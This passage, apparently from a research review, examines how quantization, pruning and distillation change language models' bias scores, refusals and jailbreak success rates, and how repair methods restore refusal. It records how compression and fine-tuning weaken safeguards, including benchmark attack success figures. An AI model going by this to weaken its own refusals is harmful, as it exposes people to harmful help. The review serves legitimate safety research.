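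On BBQ, the entropy values cluster around 0.63 because the models gave almost no probability to "unknown". If two of three options share the probability equally, the entropy is $\log 2/\log 3=0.63$. The original models were therefore often almost evenly split between the two groups in the question, and rounding changed which group they chose. Many of the BBQ flips were thus from one unjustified answer to another, since the correct answer was "unknown".

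The 21% figure needs more caution. A student checked Llama Guard's labels on three of the four free-text tests, but not on the conversation test that produced the 21%. The student agreed with 64% of the labels indicating that quantization had changed a reply's safety, and with 88% of those indicating no change. The true share in the conversation test may therefore be a good deal lower.

Clear net shifts were much rarer than flips. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the bias scores had changed significantly, and increases were about as common as decreases. This share averaged about 2% at 8 bits and 9 to 13% at 4 bits, depending on the method. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Qwen2-7B had one of the lowest shares, at 2%, while the similarly sized Ministral-8B had 9%.

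### Opposite shifts for different groups

An unchanged bias score can also hide changes that affect particular groups. Wu and colleagues used WinoBias, which tests whether a model links "he" and "she" to stereotypical occupations. After they rounded Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits with OmniQuant, its preference for the stereotyped reading rose by about 6 points for sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 for those with female pronouns. When they removed 15% of the layers instead, the preference rose by about 7 points for male pronouns and fell by about 9 for female pronouns. The overall score hardly changed in either case.

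A single change in the model could explain both movements. If compression makes Llama slightly more likely to choose mostly male occupations whatever the pronoun, the model will link "he" to "mechanic" more often, which counts as more stereotyping, and "she" to "mechanic" more often, which counts as less. The model would then have a general lean towards one set of jobs, rather than more prejudice about men and less about women, and the overall score can't show that lean.

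On BBQ, Hua and colleagues also found large differences between groups. Averaged over all models, quantization reduced biased answers about short people by 1.1% and raised those about men by 1.6%. Averaged over the builds of Qwen2.5-14B, the changes were −10.3% and +7%, a gap of about 17 points. The most extreme single builds reached −14.1% for short people and +18.6% for men. Hua and colleagues describe this as a spread of up to 33 points within the same model, but the two extremes come from different models, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 0.5 billion.

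The largest group shifts are also the least certain. After 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT, Llama's stereotyped preference for the word "secretary" fell by 53 points, but the 95% interval runs from −78 to −14. In Qwen3-8B with a tenth of its layers removed, bias about people with Down's syndrome rose by 37.5 points, with an interval from −17 to +74. Wu and colleagues selected these as the largest shifts among many small groups, where chance alone will produce some large shifts. The moderate male and female shifts on WinoBias are better evidence because each is measured on half of the test.

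### Why bias results conflict

Different measures of bias can move in opposite directions in the same model. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested two chat models and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 under seven quantization settings. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B with AWQ. RedditBias measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, and the ideal is 50%. The BBQ score uses only ambiguous questions, and the ideal is 0.

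| Measure | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias, stereotyped sentence preferred | 73.4% | 73.3% | 72.9% | 66.7% |
| BBQ, bias score | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Toxic continuations (BOLD) | 88.9% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 52.4% |
| MMLU | 63.1% | 62.0% | 64.8% | 42.6% |

At 3 bits, the model's word probabilities suggest less bias than before quantization, but its answers are more than three times as biased. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization had made both the stereotyped sentences and their counterparts less probable. They conclude that the model had become less certain rather than less biased, and that its answers show the real effect of quantization.

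A short calculation shows how uncertainty alone can lower the first measure. Suppose the model's preference for stereotyped sentences varies from pair to pair along a normal curve, and 73.4% of the pairs fall on the stereotyped side. The average preference is then 0.625 standard deviations above zero. If noise makes the preferences vary 1.5 times as much, the average is only 0.417 standard deviations above zero, and the share falls to

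$$\Phi(0.417)=66\%$$

which is almost exactly the drop in the table, even though the average preference for stereotypes is unchanged.

On BBQ, the same loss of certainty can raise the score, because a model that no longer settles on "unknown" has to name a group. If $U$ of $N$ answers are "unknown", $S$ follow the stereotype and $A$ go against it, the score used by Hua and colleagues is

$$\text{bias}=\left(1-\frac{U}{N}\right)\left(\frac{2S}{S+A}-1\right)$$

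The table applies this formula and two other measures to three invented models that each answer 100 ambiguous questions.

| Model | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Against stereotype | Bias score | Stereotyped, of all answers | Stereotyped, of answers naming a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 7 | 3 | 0.04 | 7% | 70% |
| Damaged | 60 | 24 | 16 | 0.08 | 24% | 60% |
| Guessing | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 33% | 50% |

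The damaged model's bias score is twice the careful model's, although its preference for the stereotype has weakened. With further damage, the model guesses at random and its bias score is zero. Bias rises from row to row if measured as the share of all answers that follow the stereotype, but falls if measured only among answers that name a group.

Published studies differ in this way. Rath and Maliakkal count stereotyped answers among all answers, so a model that guesses appears heavily biased. Wu and colleagues exclude "unknown" answers and compare only the two groups, which is close to the measure in the last column. That may be why they found mostly small decreases on BBQ, with changes ranging from −5 to +4 points. Readers need all three counts to tell whether a model is fairer or is just guessing.

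The results for toxicity have a similar problem. Toxic continuations fell from 88.9% to 52.4% in Llama at 3 bits and from 56.5% to 19.4% in Qwen2.5-14B. But the prompts asked for toxic text about particular groups, and heavily quantized models followed instructions less well in general. Marcuzzi and colleagues ruled out shorter replies as the main cause, but some of the apparent improvement may still come from models failing to follow the prompt.

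Quantization did not increase stereotyping in every model's answers. Qwen2.5-14B's BBQ score was 2.2 at both full precision and 3 bits, and its MMLU score fell by only 5 points. The evidence that quantization makes decisions less fair is even weaker. One test asks the model to predict people's incomes and compares its predictions for men and women. In Llama, the gap between the sexes was 6.1 points before quantization, 0.2 with 4-bit GPTQ and 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ. These differences are probably mostly noise, because the test has only 200 prompts and 8-bit rounding, which changes the weights less than 4-bit, is unlikely to do so much more damage.

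### Stereotypes after pruning

Rath and Maliakkal report the most striking rise in bias after pruning. They removed 10 to 70% of the weights from three chat models, either at random, by magnitude or with Wanda, and asked each version 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions five times. They describe a "smart pruning paradox", in which Wanda preserves perplexity best but amplifies bias most. The table gives the share of stereotyped answers with Wanda. Random guessing would give 33%.

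| Model | Original | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity | Rise in perplexity at 50% | Rise in perplexity at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 47% | 657% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 63% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 28% | 337% |

The evidence for the paradox comes from Mistral-7B at 50% sparsity. Its share of stereotyped answers rose by 84% in relative terms, to 51.9%, while perplexity hardly changed. The increase appeared in all five categories tested, from age to religion. The share was far above chance, so the model favoured stereotyped answers rather than guessing at random. In Gemma and Phi, bias stayed flat at the same sparsity even though perplexity rose much more.

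At 70% sparsity, the share of "unknown" answers had fallen below half in all three models, and in Gemma it fell from 93% to 34%. Gemma then gave stereotyped answers at the rate expected from guessing, while Phi and Mistral were 5 to 7 percentage points above that rate. Most of the apparent new prejudice in Gemma and Phi therefore comes from losing the ability to recognise that a question has no answer.

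The claim that 47 to 59% of previously unbiased questions became biased at 70% sparsity also needs this context. Rath and Maliakkal count a question as newly biased if the pruned model gives at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts. A model that guessed independently each time would do so on

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5=87\%$$

of the questions. They compare their figure with Hua and colleagues' 21% and conclude that pruning is the greater threat, but the two percentages count different things. A closer comparison is with *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), also by Rath and Maliakkal, in which, according to Ferrara, rounding to 3 bits made 6 to 21% of unbiased BBQ questions stereotypical. By that standard, Wanda at 50% sparsity did less damage in Gemma (1.3%), similar damage in Phi (7.9%) and more in Mistral (41.1%).

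Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that matter for fluent text and discards those that help a model withhold judgement. The argument resembles the one about calibration data and refusal, and has the same gap. Wanda used the same kind of calibration text for all three models but harmed only Mistral at 50% sparsity. Magnitude pruning, which uses no such text, also raised Mistral's rate of stereotyped answers, to about 41%. Mistral may simply have been the most fragile model, since before pruning it answered "unknown" to only 60% of the questions, compared with 93% for Gemma and 80% for Phi.

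### Stereotypes in free text

Multiple-choice tests can miss bias that appears when a model writes freely. Ferrara's builds of Qwen3.6-27B did well on BBQ but often produced unprompted stereotypes in open-ended answers, in all eight languages tested. It is unclear whether compression causes any of this. The share of answers in which an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found a stereotype was nearly flat, at 23.8% at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit. A smaller judge from the Qwen family reported much lower shares that rose steadily, from 4.2% to 7.8%. However, its verdicts did not correlate with those of the independent judges on a sample they all scored, so the rise is weak evidence that compression increases stereotyping.

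A different benchmark, with about 960 prompts, gives better evidence of an effect. The independent judge rated 13.5% of continuations as biased at 4 bits and 23.0% at 2 bits. The difference is far too large to be chance, and both judges rated more continuations as biased at 2 bits. Refusal, BBQ accuracy and general ability barely changed between 4 and 2 bits. This is the strongest evidence that heavy quantization can increase stereotyping while results on the usual checks stay nearly the same, but it comes from one model and compares two compressed builds with each other, not with the original.

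Ferrara argues that training directly rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for choosing the unbiased option, so both behaviours have wide margins that rounding rarely overcomes. Training seldom teaches a model not to volunteer a stereotype in an ordinary answer, so the margin there is narrow. The argument fits Hua and colleagues' finding about uncertainty, but Ferrara did not measure the margins.

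By the smaller judge's count, letting the model reason before answering roughly halved the stereotypes in Qwen3.6-27B but made almost no difference in Gemma-4-31B. Ferrara suggests that reasoning helps only if the model uses it to reconsider the stereotype.

### Moral judgement and stated preferences

Researchers have measured far less about how compression affects moral judgement. Broad audits such as *UNICOMP* and *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) include ethics scores, but these mainly measure whether a model agrees with human labels on fairly clear cases. They provide little information about dilemmas, where reasonable people disagree and compression could change a model's answer without making it less accurate. To measure such changes, researchers would need to give the original and compressed models the same dilemmas several times each and count the answers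 that change in each direction.

No published study appears to have given political or value questionnaires to both quantized models and their originals. The work on bias suggests that when a model gives two answers to a survey question nearly equal probability, rounding could easily change which one it picks, and many such changes could leave its average position unchanged. A consistent shift in one direction would be more surprising. This prediction is based on results from other kinds of question.

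Stated preferences are equally unexplored. A study registered in August 2026, before any data collection, would test whether quantization makes Qwen3-4B more or less likely to leave a conversation or express distress. It would compare the original model with 8-, 4- and 3-bit versions. In 154 scenarios the model can use a tool to end the conversation, and in 60 others a simulated user rejects its work six times in a row. The study can reliably detect a change of about 13 points in how often the model leaves, but could miss a smaller one.

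The plan excludes broken or repetitive replies and treats any badly degraded build separately, because a judge might mistake garbled text for distress. The plan contains hypotheses but no findings, so it provides no evidence yet that compression changes what a model says it wants.

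## Preserving or restoring refusal in compressed models

Attempts to repair compressed models give some evidence about what compression destroys. If a small correction brings refusal back, most of the behaviour was probably still stored in the weights, whereas if it takes training on many new examples, the model may have learned refusal again. Keeping two layers of Qwen2.5-7B's KV cache at 16 bits restored nearly all of its lost refusals, which suggests that the behaviour was still stored, but repairs to the weights are harder to interpret.

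### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* introduces a training-free method that rounds only the weights that seem to matter least for safety and fairness.

1. The researchers run 128 AdvBench examples through the original model. For each weight they compute the squared gradient of the loss, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the model's output on those examples.
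2. They do the same with ordinary instructions and subtract the result, so that weights important for everything don't dominate:

$$S_{\text{safe}}=I_{\text{safe}}-\beta\, I_{\text{general}}$$

3. They compute a similar fairness score from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and add the two scores.
4. They keep the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

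With 60% of the weights kept at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, the protected model averages 11.2 bits per weight (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4), which is more memory than an 8-bit build needs. In the same experiments, 8-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B mostly stayed close to the original models without any protection.

The researchers wanted protection mainly because quantization hurt safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. They used the harmful prompts in MultiJail, and an automatic judge sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and invalid (unintelligible or irrelevant). The table shows the percentages for Korean.

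| Model | Version | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Original | 50.9 | 40.8 | 7.6 |
| | AWQ | 45.3 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| | GPTQ | 43.9 | 46.6 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 15.2 | 26.3 | 58.1 |
| | AWQ | 9.6 | 22.4 | 67.6 |
| | GPTQ | 6.9 | 20.5 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 81.3 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| | AWQ | 80.2 | 11.4 | 8.1 |
| | GPTQ | 74.5 | 13.7 | 11.5 |

In English, GPTQ changed the safe share by less than a point in Gemma and Qwen and lowered it by 4.6 points in Llama. Gemma is the best evidence that refusal itself suffers more in Korean, because most of the safe replies it lost became unsafe ones. Llama's unsafe share in Korean fell along with its safe share, so quantization mainly damaged its already poor ability to write Korean. The same happened in Arabic, where GPTQ lowered Llama's safe share from 31.9% to 15.3% and its unsafe share from 21.4% to 15.2%.

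With protection, the share of safe responses in Korean rose to 54.5% in Gemma, 90.1% in Qwen and 66.1% in Llama. All three exceed the original models' figures, Llama's by a factor of more than four. In Arabic, Llama reached 89.1%. Preservation can't explain why the protected models scored higher than the originals, because they contain only original weights and rounded ones. Rounding errors might happen to add some refusals, but even doubling the rounding error changed compliance by less than 18 points in Kaya's experiments. A difference in how the researchers ran or judged the models seems a likelier cause of a jump of more than 50 points.

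The English results are inconclusive because AWQ did little damage there. On HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 9.7% of the time at full precision, 9.0% with AWQ and 7.3% with protection. The protected models did at least as well as the originals on AlpacaEval, which tests general ability on ordinary instructions. The researchers did not test over-refusal.

A simpler experiment in *Q-resafe* gives clearer evidence that protection works. The researchers scored each weight of Llama-2-7B-chat by its size times its gradient, kept the top-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. Across six sampling settings, attacks succeeded 18 to 30% of the time against the original model, 30 to 42% against an AWQ build and 18 to 31% against the protected build. The protected build stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the original at every setting. On MT-Bench,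 which rates conversation from 1 to 10, the protected build scored 6.52, the AWQ build 6.51 and the original 6.65.

The study selects 60% of the weights by default, so this experiment only slightly narrows down where refusal is stored. It does show that rounding the other 40% does little harm to refusal.

### Correcting a build after quantization

The full version of *Q-resafe* trains the build to behave like the original again:

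1. Both models answer the same prompts. The original's reply becomes the preferred one and the build's reply the rejected one, so nobody has to label anything.
2. The method scores the build's weights and selects the most important for safety. It repeats this at intervals, because the ranking changes during training.
3. It trains a correction to the selected weights with direct preference optimization, and rounds the correction to the build's format.

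For a prompt $x$ with preferred reply $y_o$ and rejected reply $y_b$, the training loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_o\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_o\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_b\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the unrepaired build and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the original's reply becomes more likely and the build's own reply less likely.

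The table gives the results for 4-bit builds of Llama-2-7B-chat. The original's attack success rate on AdvBench was 0.3% and its MT-Bench score 6.65.

| Share of weights updated | Attacks that succeeded | MT-Bench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unrepaired) | 42.2% | 6.4 | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 | 2.1 |

The training prompts were harmless conversations from UltraChat, which can hardly have taught the model to refuse from scratch. This is good evidence that the model still stored much of the behaviour. But the training also added something new, because the repaired model scored higher on MT-Bench than the original. The correction wasn't especially small either, since updating only a fifth of the weights left 13.9% of attacks successful, compared with 0.3% for the original.

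Fine-tuning, rather than rounding, probably caused most of the damage, as with the distilled students that trained on harmless data. The unrepaired figure of 42.2% almost exactly matches that of the study's QLoRA build, which was fine-tuned as well as rounded. An 8-bit QLoRA build was nearly as unsafe, at 41.7%, although 8-bit rounding changes the weights far less.

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the QLoRA model's attack rate only to 26.9%, while preference training on all the weights lowered it to 2.4%. Preference training on selected weights also reached 2.4%, in about a third of the time. The safety gain therefore comes from training the model to avoid its own bad replies, and selecting weights saves computation. The researchers tested general helpfulness with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which reveal little about over-refusal.

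Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, repair damage from fine-tuning openly, and use quantization as the occasion for it. They first train a simple classifier at each layer of the safe original model to separate the activations of harmful and harmless prompts. Then they quantize a fine-tuned copy to 8 bits and adjust only the quantizer's settings, which are scaling factors and the limits at which it clips large weights. For harmless prompts, the settings must keep each layer's output close to that of the fine-tuned model. For harmful prompts, they must reduce

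$$\log\left(1+e^{-z}\right)$$

where $z$ is the classifier's score and a positive score means "harmful". A harmful prompt that scores −1 has a loss of 1.31, and one that scores 3 has a loss of 0.05, so the quantizer pushes harmful prompts back to the side where the original model had placed them.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca data in which 0 to 20% of the examples were harmful. Across these mixtures, the repair lowered the average harmful score on AdvBench from 37.3% to 7.6%, while the best rival repair lowered it to 12.7%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model took 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

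The fine-tuned model had probably kept much of its ability to refuse, because so few adjustable numbers are unlikely to hold a new set of refusals. However, the classifiers supply information from the original model. Pushing everything that resembles a harmful prompt towards the harmful side could also easily cause over-refusal, and the main results cover only harmful requests and task accuracy.

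### Changing what the quantizer tries to preserve

Most quantizers choose their settings so that the build's output stays close to the original's on ordinary text. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second aim, which is to keep the build away from the pretrained base model that existed before chat and safety training. In simplified form, their loss is

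$$L=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{build}})-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{build}})$$

where KL is the same measure of distance between probabilities that distillation uses. The first term looks at the 500 tokens the chat model finds most likely, and the second at the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. The method needs no harmful prompts, only 128 samples of Wikipedia text, and took 26 minutes for Llama-2-7B, against 22 without the second term.

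With $\alpha=1$, an exact copy of the chat model does not have the lowest possible loss, although the researchers argue that it does. Suppose the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the base model gives each 0.5. With $\alpha=0.75$, the value used in the experiments, a perfect copy has a loss of −0.38. A compressed model that gives "Sorry" 0.99 has a loss of −1.07, so the loss rewards more refusal than the chat model showed. The same happens with $\alpha=1$, which may be why perplexity rose above 69,000 at that setting in a version of the method that used every token.

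In practice the method can't overshoot by much, because it adjusts only scalings and rotations that cancel out at full precision, and so can change only the rounding error. Kaya's experiments suggest this could still help, because errors of the same size can push a model towards refusal or away from it.

The measured gains are modest. With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.5% on SafetyBench without the second term and 60.1% with it, compared with 62.6% for the original model. Its MMLU score was 62.8% without the term and 62.7% with it, down from 68.3%. The new method beat the best competing method by only 0.8 points in Llama-2-7B and 0.3 points in Qwen2-7B.

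SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so a model can score badly on it and still refuse harmful requests. In Wee and colleagues' experiments on Critical Weight Protection, GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench score from 76.5% to 34.7%, but the success rate of attacks on HEx-PHI rose only from 9.7% to 11.0%. They also tested AdvBench attacks on Qwen2-7B, where the version made with their method did best, but they provide much less evidence on refusal than on SafetyBench. Their main results don't include over-refusal.

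### Training refusal to withstand noise

Developers could also prepare the model before anyone compresses it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, give a chat model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by ten steps that take account of what happens when the weights move. In each of these last steps they add a small random disturbance $\beta\mathbf v$ to the weights $\theta$, subtract the same disturbance, and compare the two losses:

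$$\mathbf g=\frac{f(\theta+\beta\mathbf v)-f(\theta-\beta\mathbf v)}{2\beta}\,\mathbf v$$

Moving against $\mathbf g$ lowers the average loss near the current weights, not just the loss at those exact weights. In theory, training should therefore end at weights where small errors do less harm. The ten steps took two and a half minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the ordinary training.

The table shows the percentage of 300 HarmBench requests that succeeded against Llama-3-8B.

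| Version | 16 bits | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 10.7 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary safety training | 6.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 |
| Plus noise steps, all layers | 6.7 | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| Plus noise steps, four sensitive layers | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 |

Ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement. It lowered the 4-bit build's rate by 12 points, and the noise steps lowered it by at most another 2.3 points, or seven requests. After ordinary training, average accuracy on 11 ability tests fell from 67.8% to 66.5% at 16 bits and from 65.3% to 62.7% with 4-bit weights. The noise steps hardly changed accuracy. The researchers did not measure over-refusal, which may also have increased.

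The choice of layers had a surprisingly large effect. When Liu and colleagues applied the noise steps to layers chosen by a pruning score instead, the 4-bit build's rate rose to 11.3% with one score and 13.7% with another, worse than with no noise steps. At 16 bits, all these versions had almost the same rate. Tiny changes to the weights may have changed which way some of them rounded. If so, some of the apparent benefit of the noise steps is also due to chance, and only repeated training runs could show how much.

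Results for a second model, Qwen2-7B, are no clearer. Rounding its weights to 4 bits lowered its attack rate from 29.7% to 27.7%, so there was no loss of safety to prevent. Ordinary training brought the 4-bit rate down to 8.7%, and the noise steps brought it down to 7.7%, a difference of three requests.

### Restored or relearned?

A repaired model can match the original's refusal rate while refusing different requests. Suppose the original refuses 80 of 100 requests, and quantization makes the model comply with 15 of those 80. A repair that restores the original behaviour brings back those 15 refusals, and the model still answers the other 20 requests. A repair that makes the model more cautious in general might bring back only ten and add five refusals that the original never gave. Both repaired models refuse 80% of requests, so telling them apart requires comparing their responses to individual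 requests with the original's. Random variation between runs would blur the difference, and running the original again would show how many changes to expect from it.

Two control experiments would help show whether a correction restores lost refusals or adds new caution. The first applies the same correction to the original model. If its refusals also increase, the correction does more than undo damage. Liu and colleagues' ordinary training fails this test because it made the 16-bit model safer too. The second applies the correction to a base model that never had safety training. If that model starts refusing, the correction doesn't depend on stored refusals. Both experiments should also measure over-refusal, which a correction can cause, as pruning aimed at harmful output did.

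On present evidence, protecting weights in Llama-2-7B-chat is the clearest case of preserving the original model's behaviour, because it involved no training and closely matched that model's attack rates. Preference training on harmless conversations probably restored refusals the model had already learned and added some new behaviour. Additional safety training before compression mostly teaches the model to refuse more.

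### Models trained at low precision

A developer can also avoid the problem with quantization-aware training, in which the model computes its answers with rounded weights while training updates a more precise copy of those weights. The final rounding should then change the model's behaviour little, because the model has already adapted to it.

Whether refusal survives depends on what the model learns during this training. *Q-resafe* tests one such method, LLM-QAT, on Llama-2-7B-chat after its safety training. When the training data consisted of harmless conversations, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 16.9% at 4 bits and 15.1% at 8 bits. The small gap between the 4-bit and 8-bit rates again suggests that the training did more damage than the rounding. When the training data contained harmful requests with harmful answers, the 4-bit rate reached 71.2%.

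OpenAI did the post-training of its open-weight gpt-oss models (2025), the stage in which a model learns to refuse, with most of the weights already in the 4-bit MXFP4 format. Kaya's MXFP4 builds were instead converted from finished 16-bit models. Because gpt-oss needed no such conversion, nothing of that kind could disturb refusal before release, and a safety test of the released weights covers the precision that most people will run. The test no longer provides that assurance once somebody fine-tunes the model or converts it to another format.

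## Whether safety behaviour fails before general ability

A safety behaviour fails before an ability if the same compressed model has lost a larger share of the behaviour than of the ability. The two must be compared within one compressed model because 4-bit rounding and 50% sparsity damage models in different ways and have no common scale.

Working out the share takes two reference points: the original model's score, and the score of a model that has nothing of the behaviour left. If these are $s_{\text{original}}$ and $s_0$, a build that scores $s$ has kept

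$$k=\frac{s-s_0}{s_{\text{original}}-s_0}$$

Ordinary retention sets $s_0$ to zero, which makes losses on MMLU look too small, because guessing earns 25%. When von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, its MMLU score fell from 61.38% to 27.57%. Retention is 45%, but after subtracting the 25 points due to guessing from both scores, the build has kept only

$$\frac{27.57-25}{61.38-25}=\frac{2.57}{36.38}=7\%$$

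The correction also affects one of their main findings, a "knowledge bias" in which compressed models keep facts much better than reasoning. The same build kept 6% of its GSM8K score, compared with 45% of its MMLU score before the correction and 7% after it, so almost none of its bias remains. Other builds still show the bias after the correction, though it is often smaller.

For refusal, nobody knows the right value of $s_0$. A completely broken model writes nonsense, which gives no harmful help, so a judge may count most of its replies as safe and its score could be close to 100%. The 2:4 build of Llama kept 95.7% of its safety score, which may partly reflect an inability to give harmful help.

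Losing a small share of refusals can still mean a large increase in harm. The same build refused 87.0% of plain requests for misuse before pruning and 59.5% afterwards. It kept 68% of its refusals, far more than the share it kept of its MMLU score, but the proportion of requests it failed to refuse tripled, from 13.0% to 40.5%.

### Early results on 13-billion-parameter models

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) made an early broad comparison of general ability and safety-related behaviour in compressed models. They compressed three 13-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna) with two quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ, at 3, 4 and 8 bits, and with three pruning methods in the 2:4 pattern. They measured general ability with MMLU, and trustworthiness on eight dimensions: stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics and three kinds of robustness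 to unusual or misleading input.

The models quantized to 4 bits stayed close to the originals, while pruning half the weights did clear damage. At 3 bits, scores on several of the eight dimensions fell even though general performance did not, which gave early support to the view that safety behaviour fails before general ability.

In the pruning results, neither safety behaviour nor general ability consistently fails first. The table gives the change in points after pruning with Wanda, with positive numbers showing improvement.

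| Measure | Llama 2 Chat | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −17.9 | −19.0 |
| Ethics | −31.8 | +22.3 |
| Toxicity | −31.7 | +12.4 |
| Privacy | −14.7 | −10.5 |
| Fairness | +6.2 | +28.1 |
| Stereotypes | −5.0 | −38.0 |

Both models lost about the same amount on MMLU, but their ethics and toxicity scores moved in opposite directions. Some of these changes may come from the scoring. Hong and colleagues treat any answer outside the expected set, such as something other than "agree" or "disagree", as a refusal. A refusal counts as safe on the privacy test but wrong on one robustness test. A compressed model that no longer follows the answer format can therefore gain or lose points without any change in its values. None of the eight dimensions directly measures whether a model declines harmful requests.

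### Seventeen builds of two models

Von Rad and colleagues compared ability and safety in nine builds of Llama-3.1-8B and eight of Qwen2.5-7B. Six are quantized, eight have half their weights pruned, and three are distilled. The researchers averaged each build's retention on tests of knowledge, multilingual understanding, reasoning and following instructions. They then ranked the builds by this average and by each of six reliability scores, which draw on 30 datasets.

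The rankings for truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated strongly with the ranking for performance (0.73 to 0.90), while the correlation for safety was −0.04. The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not significant, but with only 17 builds, the true correlations could be anywhere from zero to fairly strong.

The safety score did not consistently fall more or less than the knowledge and reasoning scores. Four compressed models kept a smaller share of their safety score than of either other score, seven kept a larger share, and six kept a share between the two. For example, a Minitron model made by narrowing Llama's layers kept 95% of its knowledge score, 84% of its safety score and 61% of its reasoning score. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that developers can't infer safety from retained performance.

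The safety score, however, averages three different things: refusing plain requests for misuse, resisting jailbreaks, and answering the harmless prompts in XSTest. In the 2:4 Llama build, retention on these was 68%, 105% and 114%, which averages to 95.7%. The build lost almost a third of its refusals of plain misuse requests, but it also answered more of the harmless prompts, which offset part of that loss in the average.

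The jailbreak figures look unreliable. Of the 19 in the detailed results, 13 also appear among the figures for plain misuse requests, matching to two decimal places and often for a different build. The original Llama's jailbreak score is 86.97%, which isn't possible with the 1,300 jailbreak prompts listed, since 1,130 would give 86.92% and 1,131 would give 87.00%. Three different builds of Qwen all score 35.00%. A copying error seems likely. The automatic judge also agreed with human labels least often on this test, on 8 of 13 replies, compared with all 13 for plain misuse requests.

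Ranking the same 17 builds only by how well they retain plain refusal of misuse requests gives a correlation with performance of 0.83, about as strong as for truthfulness or ethics. This is almost the opposite of the result for the full safety score, so the claim that performance does not predict safety depends on the score's jailbreak and over-refusal parts.

The next table shows the percentage of the original score that each build kept. The MMLU and BBQ figures exclude the points expected from guessing, which are 25 for MMLU and 33.3 for BBQ. SmoothQuant rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. Low-Rank Clone combines distillation with a gentler form of pruning.

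| Model | Build | MMLU | GSM8K | BBQ | Plain refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4-bit | 100 | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 100 | 93 | 86 | 102 |
| | SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 93 | 95 | 51 | 100 |
| | SparseGPT, 50% | 64 | 48 | 39 | 92 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 43 | 25 | 37 | 90 |
| | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 9 | 12 | 22 | 79 |
| | Wanda, 2:4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 68 |
| | Minitron, narrower layers | 91 | 67 | 22 | 41 |
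| | Minitron, fewer layers | 99 | 39 | 23 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | 98 | 100 | 103 | 98 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 98 | 100 | 91 | 97 |
| | SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 99 | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| | SparseGPT, 50% | 89 | 86 | 96 | 90 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 90 | 87 | 92 | 94 |
| | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 65 | 48 | 25 | 87 |
| | Wanda, 2:4 | 63 | 45 | 32 | 92 |
| | Low-Rank Clone | 85 | 74 | 100 | 89 |

In all eight pruned builds, plain refusal held up better than MMLU and GSM8K scores, although the differences are small for Qwen at 50% unstructured sparsity. The 2:4 builds of Llama are weak evidence, because a model that has lost nearly all its knowledge may be unable to help with any request, harmful or not. The 2:4 builds of Qwen are stronger evidence, because they still answered more than half of the MMLU questions correctly. They kept about 90% of their refusals but less than half of their GSM8K accuracy. This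 supports the idea that refusing an openly harmful request is one of a chat model's most strongly trained behaviours.

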